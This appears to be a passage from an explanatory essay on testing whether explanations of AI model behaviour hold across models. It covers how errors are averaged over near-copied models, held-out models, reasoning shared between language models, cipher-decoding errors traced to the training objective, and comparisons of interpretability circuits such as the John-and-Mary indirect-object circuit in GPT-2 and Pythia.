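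The required answer format can also cause errors that no explanation of the task would predict. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) made language models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Qwen3-8B often put a formatting command for boxed answers into its reasoning, which biased it towards answering "A", and its accuracy fell.

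The choice of inputs can affect the score as much as the explanation does. If a classifier labels one photograph in a thousand "tench", a rule that always predicts "not tench" has an error of only 0.001. On a set where the classifier labels half the photographs "tench", the same rule has an error of 0.5. A fair test therefore needs inputs that lead to different outputs. To compare two explanations, it also needs inputs on which they disagree, such as photographs of fingers without a fish and of a fish without fingers.

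Finally, the formula gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many people use it or whether it is a slightly altered copy of another model.

### How near-copies can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, three companies have each trained an image classifier whose output is a probability. Two explanations are meant to cover all three classifiers, with these mean squared errors:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean |
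| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.183 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.060 |

Explanation 1 is nearly perfect for A but useless for B and C. A rule that predicted 0.5 for every photograph would miss by at most 0.5, so its squared error could not exceed 0.25. Explanation 1 does no better than that on B and worse on C. Explanation 2 is not very accurate for any of the three models, but its mean error is lower.

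Now suppose someone publishes nine slightly altered copies of A, and both explanations fit the copies exactly as well as they fit A. The mean for explanation 1 becomes

(10 × 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.29) / 12 = 0.053,

while explanation 2 stays at 0.060. Explanation 1 now ranks first, although we have learned almost nothing new, because copies of A are hardly independent evidence. If we first average within each family of models and then average the families, the means return to 0.183 and 0.060.

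Whether to average by model or by family depends on the purpose. If the twelve models are twelve products and an auditor wants to know how well an explanation fits the typical product, the plain average over models is correct. For a claim about how classifiers work in general, the average should be by family, so that copies don't get extra weight. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the errors, since in this example the choice determines which explanation scores better.

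One can also count the models an explanation covers, which is closer to the definition of breadth but requires setting a tolerance for the mean squared error. With a tolerance of 0.10, explanation 2 covers all three original models and explanation 1 covers only A. At 0.05, explanation 1 still covers A, but explanation 2 covers none. A claim that an explanation "holds for three models" is therefore incomplete without the tolerance.

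The right tolerance depends on the use. An error of 0.06 means a typical miss of about 0.24, the square root of 0.06. That may be good enough for predicting whether a classifier will lean towards "tench", but not for predicting its exact confidence. Publishing the error for each model is best, because readers can then apply their own tolerance.

Publishing each error also shows the worst case, which an average can hide. If an explanation had errors of 0, 0 and 0.18, its mean error would be the same as explanation 2's, but someone who relied on it for the third model would be badly misled. Researchers can also use the worst cases to improve an explanation. If explanation 1 fails on B and C, they can look for what those two models share that A lacks, and add it as a variable.

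### Holding models back

These scores can't detect an explanation that merely stores the answers, like the twenty decision trees described earlier. A lookup table listing the outputs of A, B and C for every test photograph would have zero error. It would beat both explanations on average and worst-case error and would cover all three models at any tolerance, but it would make no prediction about a fourth model, D.

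Researchers can produce a table like this one by accident. If they add an exception whenever a model doesn't fit the explanation, the error on the models they have seen will keep falling, whether or not the explanation improves. They can avoid this by testing the explanation on models it was not built from, just as machine learning developers test a model on examples it did not learn from. For instance, they can build the explanation from A and B, write down what it predicts for C, and only then run C. If they have only a few models, they can repeat this with A and then B held out.

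The held-out model should come from a different family. If D were a near-copy of A, the table's entry for A would predict D almost perfectly.

Researchers may look up any property of D that the explanation cites, such as how often fingers appear in its training photographs, but they may not adjust the explanation to fit D's outputs. If an explanation needs a number fitted to each model, such as a hallucination threshold measured separately for each species, they can fit the number on some inputs and test the explanation on others. If they revise the explanation because it failed on D, D is no longer a held-out model, and they need another one for the test.

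Some existing tests of explanations also use a second model. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists several in which the models learn from the same data. For example, Hvilshøj and colleagues test counterfactuals, which are altered inputs meant to change a model's answer, and accept one as plausible only if it also changes the second model's answer. Jiang and colleagues instead make many small changes to the original model's parameters and count how many counterfactuals still work on all the resulting versions. This resembles the small retraining changes that would test a rule's depth, but involves no retraining.

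DFKI warns that agreement between models does not always reflect the quality of an explanation, because different architectures may learn different but equally valid reasons for an answer. Suppose painting over the fingers changes classifier A's answer but not classifier B's. The explanation that A relies on the fingers is still correct, but it doesn't extend to B. Testing it on B therefore measures how widely it applies, not how accurately it describes A.

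### Giving one model's reasoning to another

In the experiment described earlier, Pal and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation by inserting one model's written reasoning into other models. They used five reasoning models and 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. In Instruction Induction, it sees five input-output pairs and writes the instruction that connects them. A separate model, o4-mini, deleted any sentence that stated the answer from the reasoning.

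On the medical calculations, sharing a piece of reasoning raised agreement between different models from 25% to 66%. That is higher than how often a single model agreed with itself when it produced its reasoning in two different ways, which was between 20% and about 50% of the time.

On Instruction Induction, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%, and this required "ensembled" reasoning, in which several models each proposed continuations of up to 15 tokens, another model picked the one it scored as most likely, and the process repeated until the reasoning was complete. Pal and colleagues scored these answers by similarity but required exact matches for the medical answers, so the percentages for the two benchmarks are not comparable.

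Some of the shared answers were wrong, and reasoning from a weak model could make a stronger one worse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 45% of the medical problems with no reasoning and 43% with its own reasoning. It solved only 24% with reasoning from Nemotron, the smallest of the five models, and 26% with reasoning from OpenThinker. Nemotron improved from 14% with its own reasoning to 34% with reasoning from QwQ, a much larger model.

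Nemotron solved 39% of the problems when given GPT-OSS's complete reasoning, but only 26% once o4-mini had removed the stated answers. Even without the answer, a calculation written out up to its last line leaves the next model little to work out, so agreement is fairly easy to find on the medical benchmark.

Four of the five models are also probably related. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DAPO-Qwen-32B are named after Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and QwQ-32B comes from Qwen's developers. OpenThinker-7B probably descends from Qwen too, which would leave GPT-OSS as the only model from outside the family. Six of the ten pairs of models would then be within one family. It would be more informative to report how often GPT-OSS agrees with the Qwen models separately from how often they agree with each other. Pal and colleagues caution that models could share a bias towards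 a particular explanation.

They also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate written reasoning for medical problems. The participants preferred reasoning that produced more agreement between models, and their ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy. But this trend is based on only four sources of reasoning. The participants also rated how clear the reasoning was instead of using it to solve problems, mainly because many of them lacked the medical knowledge. Their ratings did not always match how much the reasoning helped other models. They found GPT-OSS's reasoning much less clear than DAPO's, although the models' average accuracy was about the same with either (39% and 38%).

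In a further experiment, Pal and colleagues trained two small models on medical calculations by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They then gave each model's reasoning to the original five models. Training the first, a Llama model, raised the five models' agreement from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. Training the second, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, raised their agreement from 11% to 39% but left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 29% compared with 30% before.

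### Good explanations and influential texts

So agreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is good. It might not even show that the explanation's content matters, since any long, confident-looking text could push models towards the same answer. Ballon and colleagues tested this by giving five models their own reasoning back in stages, along with three kinds of substitute of the same length: random tokens, reasoning about a different question, and the original reasoning with its tokens shuffled.

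The complete original reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points compared with no reasoning. Random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points. Reasoning about another question never helped by more than 3 points and in one case lowered accuracy by 18. Shuffled reasoning helped by up to 11 points, so some of the benefit comes from the words alone, but most of it depends on the information the text gives about the question. The influence that Pal and colleagues measured is therefore unlikely to come only from length or style.

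But relevant content can still mislead. Ballon and colleagues also took unfinished reasoning that had led a weaker model to a wrong answer and gave it to a stronger one. The stronger model often repeated the mistake when it had to answer immediately, but often recovered when it could continue reasoning first. How much the two models agree can therefore depend on how long the second one has to examine the text. Pal and colleagues closed the reasoning and asked for an answer, so their test is closer to the immediate-answer condition.

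Researchers could separate an explanation's quality from its influence on other models by planting mistakes. For example, they could change one step in a correct calculation so that it leads to a wrong result. If other models follow the altered version as readily as the original, their agreement shows only that they follow the text they are given. Their agreement is better evidence that the reasoning is sound if they follow the original and reject the altered version.

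Even sound reasoning may not explain why the first model gave its answer, because the model may have reached the answer in some other way and then written a plausible derivation. For an explanation in the sense of G(b, X), we need to know what the model would have done with a different input. If the model wrote that the result depends on the patient's weight, researchers can change the weight in the notes, rerun the model, and see whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. They can then repeat the test on other models, without showing them the first model's reasoning, to see whether the explanation is true of those models too.

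### Predicting errors from the training objective

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of language models' errors that researchers can test on new models without giving those models anything to read. It starts from the task that language models mainly learn, predicting the next word in internet text (autoregression), and argues that this task still influences them when people use them for something else. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a computational-level analysis, which explains a system by the problem it has to solve, whatever goes on inside it.

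Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding a message means moving every letter back the same number of places. This procedure is equally easy for any shift and any message, so a system that followed it would do equally well on all of them.

McCoy and colleagues expected language models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule,

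P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second how common that answer is as text. Only the correct answer fits the message, so the second factor matters only because the model's estimate of the fit is imprecise. Suppose the right word is "chanted", and the model estimates that it fits the code six times as well as "changed". If "changed" is ten times as likely in that sentence, "changed" scores higher, by 10 to 6. GPT-4 made this substitution in a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

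The same reasoning led to two more predictions. Models should do better on tasks that are common in their training text, because they have had more practice estimating the fit. The probability of the input should matter less often, because models can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its accuracy also depended on the shift, which is the number of places each letter moves in the alphabet. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, GPT-4 decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

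The explanation is well suited to testing on new models because its variables are not properties of any particular model. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability of sentences with an older model, GPT-2, and counted how often each shift occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text, so they could predict which messages should be harder before running any of the models they were testing. The preprint covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the later paper added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

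These predictions are about which of two cases will be harder, not how often a model will succeed, so Buijsman's squared error doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, one can count how many comparisons match the predictions. McCoy and colleagues tested for an effect of output probability in 25 combinations of task and model, covering five tasks, and found a significant effect in all but two. In one exception, Gemini 1.0 solved no ciphers, so it could not do worse on unlikely sentences. The other exception, Claude 3 forming acronyms, is a real failure of the prediction.

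The most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and below 3% on every other shift. Claude 3 also did best on 13, but it did well on some rare shifts too, so GPT-4's scores would have been a poor guide to Claude 3's. Models were also better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse, and at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters. The probability of the input mattered little in most tasks, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted, but it mattered a lot when they asked for the birthdays of public figures. This also fits their explanation, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must have seen it in training.

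But these results don't show that next-word prediction is responsible. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of sentences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. All five models learned to predict words from web text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the text. To separate them, researchers would have to train one model on the same text with a different objective, and another with the same objective on text in which a shift of 12 is common.

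### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI's o1 was close to a held-out model because it came out a year after the preprint, when McCoy and colleagues had already published their predictions and test sets. OpenAI had also trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step, which changes the training objective that the explanation cites. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 a selection of the earlier tasks.

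The effect of output probability remained. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. This 45-point gap was no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 was much better overall. It also tended to use more tokens of hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely, which gives a second measure of difficulty.

The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared, with o1 doing about as well on the rare version as on the common one in all five pairs of tasks. For acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. A difference can't show up when a model makes almost no errors, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i" and decode messages whose answers were less likely. On these harder tasks, o1 did better on the common version. It also used far more tokens for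 the rare version in two of the five original pairs, but about the same number in the other three.

This supports the explanation less strongly than the result for output probability. McCoy and colleagues designed the harder tests after the original ones had shown no difference, so the tests need repeating on another reasoning model. The explanation also didn't clearly predict what o1 would do. They thought training for reasoning might remove the effects, but that the effects might also persist because o1 had probably learned from next-word prediction too. Either outcome would have fit their view that every stage of training influences how a model behaves. The explanation would need a variable for how much reasoning training a model has had, and a rule for how the effects depend on it, to make a riskier prediction.

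Later tests also suggest that reasoning training weakens the effect of task frequency. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) included Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. It is about as simple as a shift cipher but less common in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still. Most models solved almost none of the more complex ciphers, but those ciphers are both rarer and harder, so we can't tell whether rarity or difficulty caused the failures.

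Two examples in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) illustrate the effect of output probability on single words. GPT-4o correctly recovered "good deeds bring joy" from text encoded with a shift of 6, which is rare, but failed on the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, one of the most common. It answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe", decoding the second word correctly but turning the first into an English word, as one would expect from the Bayesian argument. Two examples prove little, but *CipherBank* (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Models generally decrypted familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, better than the kind of private data people actually encrypt. The two kinds of text may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the probability of the answer.

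All these studies compared performance without changing how often tasks appeared in the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) instead describes an experiment that added examples of a special task to the training data of OLMo, an open language model, and controlled how often the task appeared. Only the larger models learned the task when it was rare. This is better evidence that frequency itself makes a difference, because a task that is rare on the internet may also be difficult in ways that nobody has measured. The experiment also shows that how common a task must be before a model learns it depends on the model's size, which the original explanation did not include. A performance gap between common and rare tasks in a small model may therefore be absent from a large one.

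Counting provides another test, across many more models. McCoy and colleagues found that models were often most accurate at counting the words in a list when the total was a multiple of ten, since round numbers are more common in text. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a row of "a"s, and lengthened the row until the model failed. Each model counted reliably up to a certain length, then suddenly began giving answers that were far off. These wrong answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100, and 500 was the most common.

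The training-objective explanation fits the wrong answers well. Once a model can no longer track the count, many numbers seem about equally compatible with the input, so it tends to give the most common ones. The explanation fits the reliable range too, because how common a number is shouldn't matter while the model assigns high probability to one count. But it doesn't explain why the change from reliable to wrong answers is so abrupt, or why replacing the repeated symbol or the separator changed the limit for several models. Reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens without counting much further, and some did worse, so reasoning training helped less here than it had with ciphers.

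Dai and Fan propose that a model has a limited number of internal states that it can use for counting, somewhat like fingers, and starts guessing when it runs out. This is compatible with the training-objective explanation, because their proposal concerns when a model fails and the training-objective explanation concerns what it answers afterwards. The limit differs from model to model, and Dai and Fan had to measure it separately for each one. Their explanation predicts that a new model will fail suddenly, but not at what length.

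## Testing whether two models use the same mechanism

Scores based on outputs can't show whether two models reach their answers by the same internal steps, so a claim that they share a mechanism needs evidence from inside both. Much of that evidence comes from one small task, in which a language model completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that this task is convenient to study. The answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and researchers can change the names, places and objects without changing the task.

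### Finding a circuit by intervening

The basic tool is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. In the first, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves every component's output. The second uses a sentence with the relevant information changed, for example "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the answer is "John". The third repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's output with that component's output from the other run.

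Suppose we run the original sentence but replace one attention head's output with the output it had for the changed sentence. If the model now scores "John" above "Mary", it needed that head's original output to answer "Mary". We can also run the changed sentence and restore one head's original output to see whether this is enough to make the model answer "Mary" again. Researchers often measure the effect by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the model converts scores into probabilities.

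Patching components by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. A program called ACDC tests each connection between components and removes it if patching it changes the model's output by no more than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model's output less closely.

To check a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula for this "faithfulness":

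f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, G is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything patched and 2.4 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8.

### John and Mary in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) suppress the repeated name, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. They tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it included everything the model used, and whether all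 of it was needed. The results supported their explanation but left some gaps.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. About 78% of its heads also belonged to the circuit for a seemingly unrelated task, naming the colour of an object in a list. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in their training. The algorithm stayed the same even when the heads that carried it out changed, though larger models used more components.

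But Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the Pythia circuit, though consistent across sizes, differs from the GPT-2 circuit. Wang and colleagues' explanation therefore seems to cover one family of models rather than language models in general. To reach such a conclusion, researchers have to work out what the important heads do in each model, which takes a lot of manual work and some judgement about what counts as the same role.

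### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva propose a test called Congruity that doesn't require describing either mechanism. They define an "interpretation" as a human-readable account of how a model does a task, and call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can examine every such model, so the test uses a sample of them.

Researchers build the sample by changing components of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task. This leaves the circuit untouched, so every variant should still use its model's original mechanism. The researchers then run the variants on the same inputs and record their representations. The distance between two variants is the error left after predicting each one's representations from the other's with the best linear map, which can only stretch, rotate and combine directions.

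In each round, the test draws two variants of model 1 and two of model 2. It checks whether a variant of model 1 is at least as close to the other variant of model 1 as to a variant of model 2, and then makes the same check starting from model 2. If s is the number of times the variant of the same model was at least as close, after n rounds the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models share a mechanism, variants of model 2 are effectively more variants of model 1, so a variant should be closer to its own model about half the time. A test with 100 rounds (n = 100) makes 200 comparisons. If the variant is closer to its own model in 100 of them (s = 100), s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If it is closer in all 200, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If it is closer in 150, the score is 0.5.

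A weakness of the formula is that it uses only the total number of comparisons that favour the same model. Suppose model 1's variants are always closest to each other, while model 2's variants are so scattered that they are always closer to model 1's than to each other. Then 100 of the 200 comparisons favour the same model, and the score is a perfect 1, although the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. Reporting each model's count separately would reveal this.

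Sun and Toneva first tried the test on a case where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six solutions and programmed each into a transformer. Four of the solutions sort the list first. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, because ten sorted numbers between 1 and 10 alternate only if none is missing. The other two solutions look for duplicates, for example by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each number and checking whether any two counts are equal.

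For each solution, they trained 100 variants to use the same internal steps but varied the architecture, with two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and representations of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 models were right at least 96% of the time, so their outputs alone would hardly distinguish them. Scores were high between variants of the same solution and lower between different solutions. Different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting solution and a duplicate-finding one scored only 0.01. The test can therefore detect a partial resemblance as well as a complete match.

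They then applied it to the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by patching heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads had when the two names were swapped, then compared the variants' representations on 200 sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier examinations of the circuits by Merullo and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B scored as equivalent, so a researcher could study the smaller model and apply the explanation to the larger.

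Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 medium, and so did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the models' name-mover heads may have similar representations. If so, the two families share part of the mechanism, as the sorting solutions did. But the two GPT-2 models supposedly use the same circuit, so it would be odd for Pythia-160M to share more of the mechanism with GPT-2 medium than with GPT-2 small.

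The result for language models is also weaker evidence than the calibration. In the calibration, variants of one solution were separately trained networks of different shapes. The language-model variants were copies of one network with a few heads patched, so the calibration doesn't show how well the test works on such variants. Pythia models also share their training data and most of their design, which could make their representations similar even if they use different mechanisms for this task. Ruling this out would require a low score between two models from the same family that do the same task in different ways.

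The same score can mean different things on different tasks. Sun and Toneva also compared two processes within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech, and got 0.48 over all tokens. That is higher than the average for two different ways of sorting a list. They therefore used 0.48 as a baseline and looked for tokens that scored higher. As they had expected, closing brackets and the punctuation at the end of a sentence scored higher, because predicting these depends mostly on grammar.

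The test has some mathematical support. Let d be the distance between two models' representations, and let D be the distance between their interpretations, meaning how far the most remote implementation of either one is from the nearest implementation of the other. Under Sun and Toneva's assumptions,

(d − s) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + s + 2ω.

In this formula, s allows for differences between the models' outputs and for what the representations leave out. L is how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the representations, and ω is the error in recovering the circuit's activity from the representations. The terms κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. The left side implies that if the representations are very different, the interpretations must differ too. But similar representations guarantee similar interpretations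 only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. A vague interpretation such as "the model picks the right name somehow" has extremely varied implementations, so even identical representations would be almost no guarantee that the interpretations are similar.

### Carrying a circuit to a larger model

If a small and a large model share a mechanism, the small model's circuit should help researchers find the large model's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They took scores for how important each of the smaller model's components is to a task and multiplied them by a table of weights, W, to predict the importance of each component in the larger model. For the Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, W connects 528 components in the smaller model to 700 in the larger, so it has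 about 370,000 weights.

To train W, Shao and colleagues converted each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, called a mask. They then ran the larger model with every component's output set to

mask × original output + (1 − mask) × output for a changed input.

They adjusted W until the model's answers resembled its normal ones, with a penalty for keeping too many components. In the hardest version of the test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

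Shao and colleagues scored each predicted circuit by its average faithfulness as they increased the number of components kept from none to all. A random W scored 0.25. Averaged over the six tasks, W scored 0.44 on tasks it was not trained on, while a standard method that looked for circuits directly in the larger model scored 0.38. On the John-and-Mary task, the scores were closer, at 0.31 and 0.28. They suggest that W did better because small models may give a cleaner signal. Another possible reason is that they trained W to make circuits in the larger model faithful, whereas the standard method estimates each component's importance separately.

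W has so many weights that it might have learned which components of the larger model are generally useful, without relying on the smaller model at all. To check this, Shao and colleagues scrambled the smaller model's scores before applying W. The average fell to 0.30, so most of the gain depends on which components matter in the smaller model. On one set of science questions, though, the result was 0.40 with scrambled scores, compared with 0.47 with the real ones. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family.

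A successful transfer shows that components that matter in one model correspond to components that matter in the other, but not that they do the same thing. A head that suppresses "John" could correspond to one that copies "Mary", because each is important whenever its model does this task.

### Three models with a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared models from different families and mostly found differences. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a "mixture of experts", which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. For each model, Xu selected heads by what they attend to, such as the previous token or the repeated name. He then replaced their outputs with an average, which removes the information they carry, and measured the change in accuracy. On the John-and-Mary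 task, the changes in percentage points were:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head was different in each model. Xu also tested the models on three other tasks: completing a range of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. He reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same most important type of head with a similar effect. This is slightly too strong, because previous-token heads were the most important type for the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

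Removing any heads can hurt a model, so Xu compared each result with ten random removals of the same number of heads from the same layers. For OLMoE, removing the name-mover heads lowered performance by 18 points, while the random removals lowered it by only half a point on average. In OLMo, random removals lowered it by almost 10 points, so the 17-point drop in the table is less impressive. The control worked badly for heads in the first layer, where removing almost any five did a lot of damage.

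The three models may have more in common than Xu's ranking suggests. Removing S-inhibition heads hurt Pythia and OLMo almost equally, but these heads rank first in OLMo and second in Pythia because removing previous-token heads hurt Pythia even more. In OLMoE, removing S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore seem to contribute to the task in all three models. The models differ more clearly in their dependence on previous-token heads, since Pythia can't do the task without them and the other two do better without them.

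Removing heads separately and ranking the effects can also miss heads that substitute for each other. Removing Pythia's name-mover heads alone slightly improved its accuracy. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy to 37.6%, more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone did, and made the model prefer "John" on average.

Two papers also disagree about GPT-2 small. Xu reports that it gets only 13% of the John-and-Mary sentences right and therefore can't do the task, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. Different sentences or scoring may explain the gap. Xu's comparison of the three larger models leaves out GPT-2 but uses the same sentences and scoring as the GPT-2 test, so someone should repeat it with other sentences.

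### Different circuits for the same computation

Before concluding that two models differ, we need to know how much two circuits from the same model can differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to produce the target. The task is the same whichever words are used. The researchers took the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

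Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and circuits for rare words were larger. But connections that ACDC had found for only one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word inputs also gave no sign of different computations. The differences between the lists of connections were therefore not enough to show that the models process rare words in a special way.

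Even repeated runs on words from the same band produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a model can send the same information along two routes, ACDC can remove either one, but not both. A small change in the examples may determine which route it removes first. The circuit from a single run is therefore one of several that would have passed the test, and two researchers studying the same model can easily publish different ones.

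To check that their methods could find a real difference, they also trained small transformers to either copy a word from the text or ignore the text and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, the two rules used different components, and the circuits differed both in their connections and in what they could do. The negative result for copying covers only connections between whole components, so features inside a component could still differ.

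The strictness of the test also matters. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may therefore both seem to explain a model when neither does.

### Several mechanisms in one model

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model always does a task in the same way. Rai and colleagues first showed that if a model used several mechanisms for a task, a circuit search would not reveal it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, a task in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. A circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit explains the other's task. But when Rai and colleagues mixed examples of both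 tasks, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

They then created variants of single tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, adding a third person, or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other's examples. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. Qwen's circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own examples but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

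When only one of two circuits works on the other's examples, the result is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may overlap. The share of connections that two circuits had in common was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. It was typically 54% when both circuits worked on each other's examples, 55% when only one did, and 45% when neither did.

Rai and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues reach different conclusions because they changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones left the copying mechanism intact, while changing the form of a sentence or the position of the answer often stopped a circuit from working. Both teams reached these conclusions by running a circuit on examples it was not built from, which is more reliable than comparing lists of connections.

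Comparing models on the John-and-Mary task is complicated because the circuit found can depend on the kind of sentence used, even within one model. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of sentence variants transferred in both directions. If a circuit found in GPT-2 with active sentences differs from one found in Pythia with passive sentences, the sentences may explain the difference. Even when both models are tested on the same sentences, each circuit describes only how its model handles that kind of sentence. Networks trained on modular addition can also contain two circuits at once.

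A fair comparison would therefore use the same kinds of sentence in both models, run the search several times in each, and test every circuit on every kind of sentence. A difference between the models needs explaining only if it is larger than the differences among the circuits found within each model. If versions of a model trained from different random seeds are available, as they are for Pythia, the comparison should include them too.

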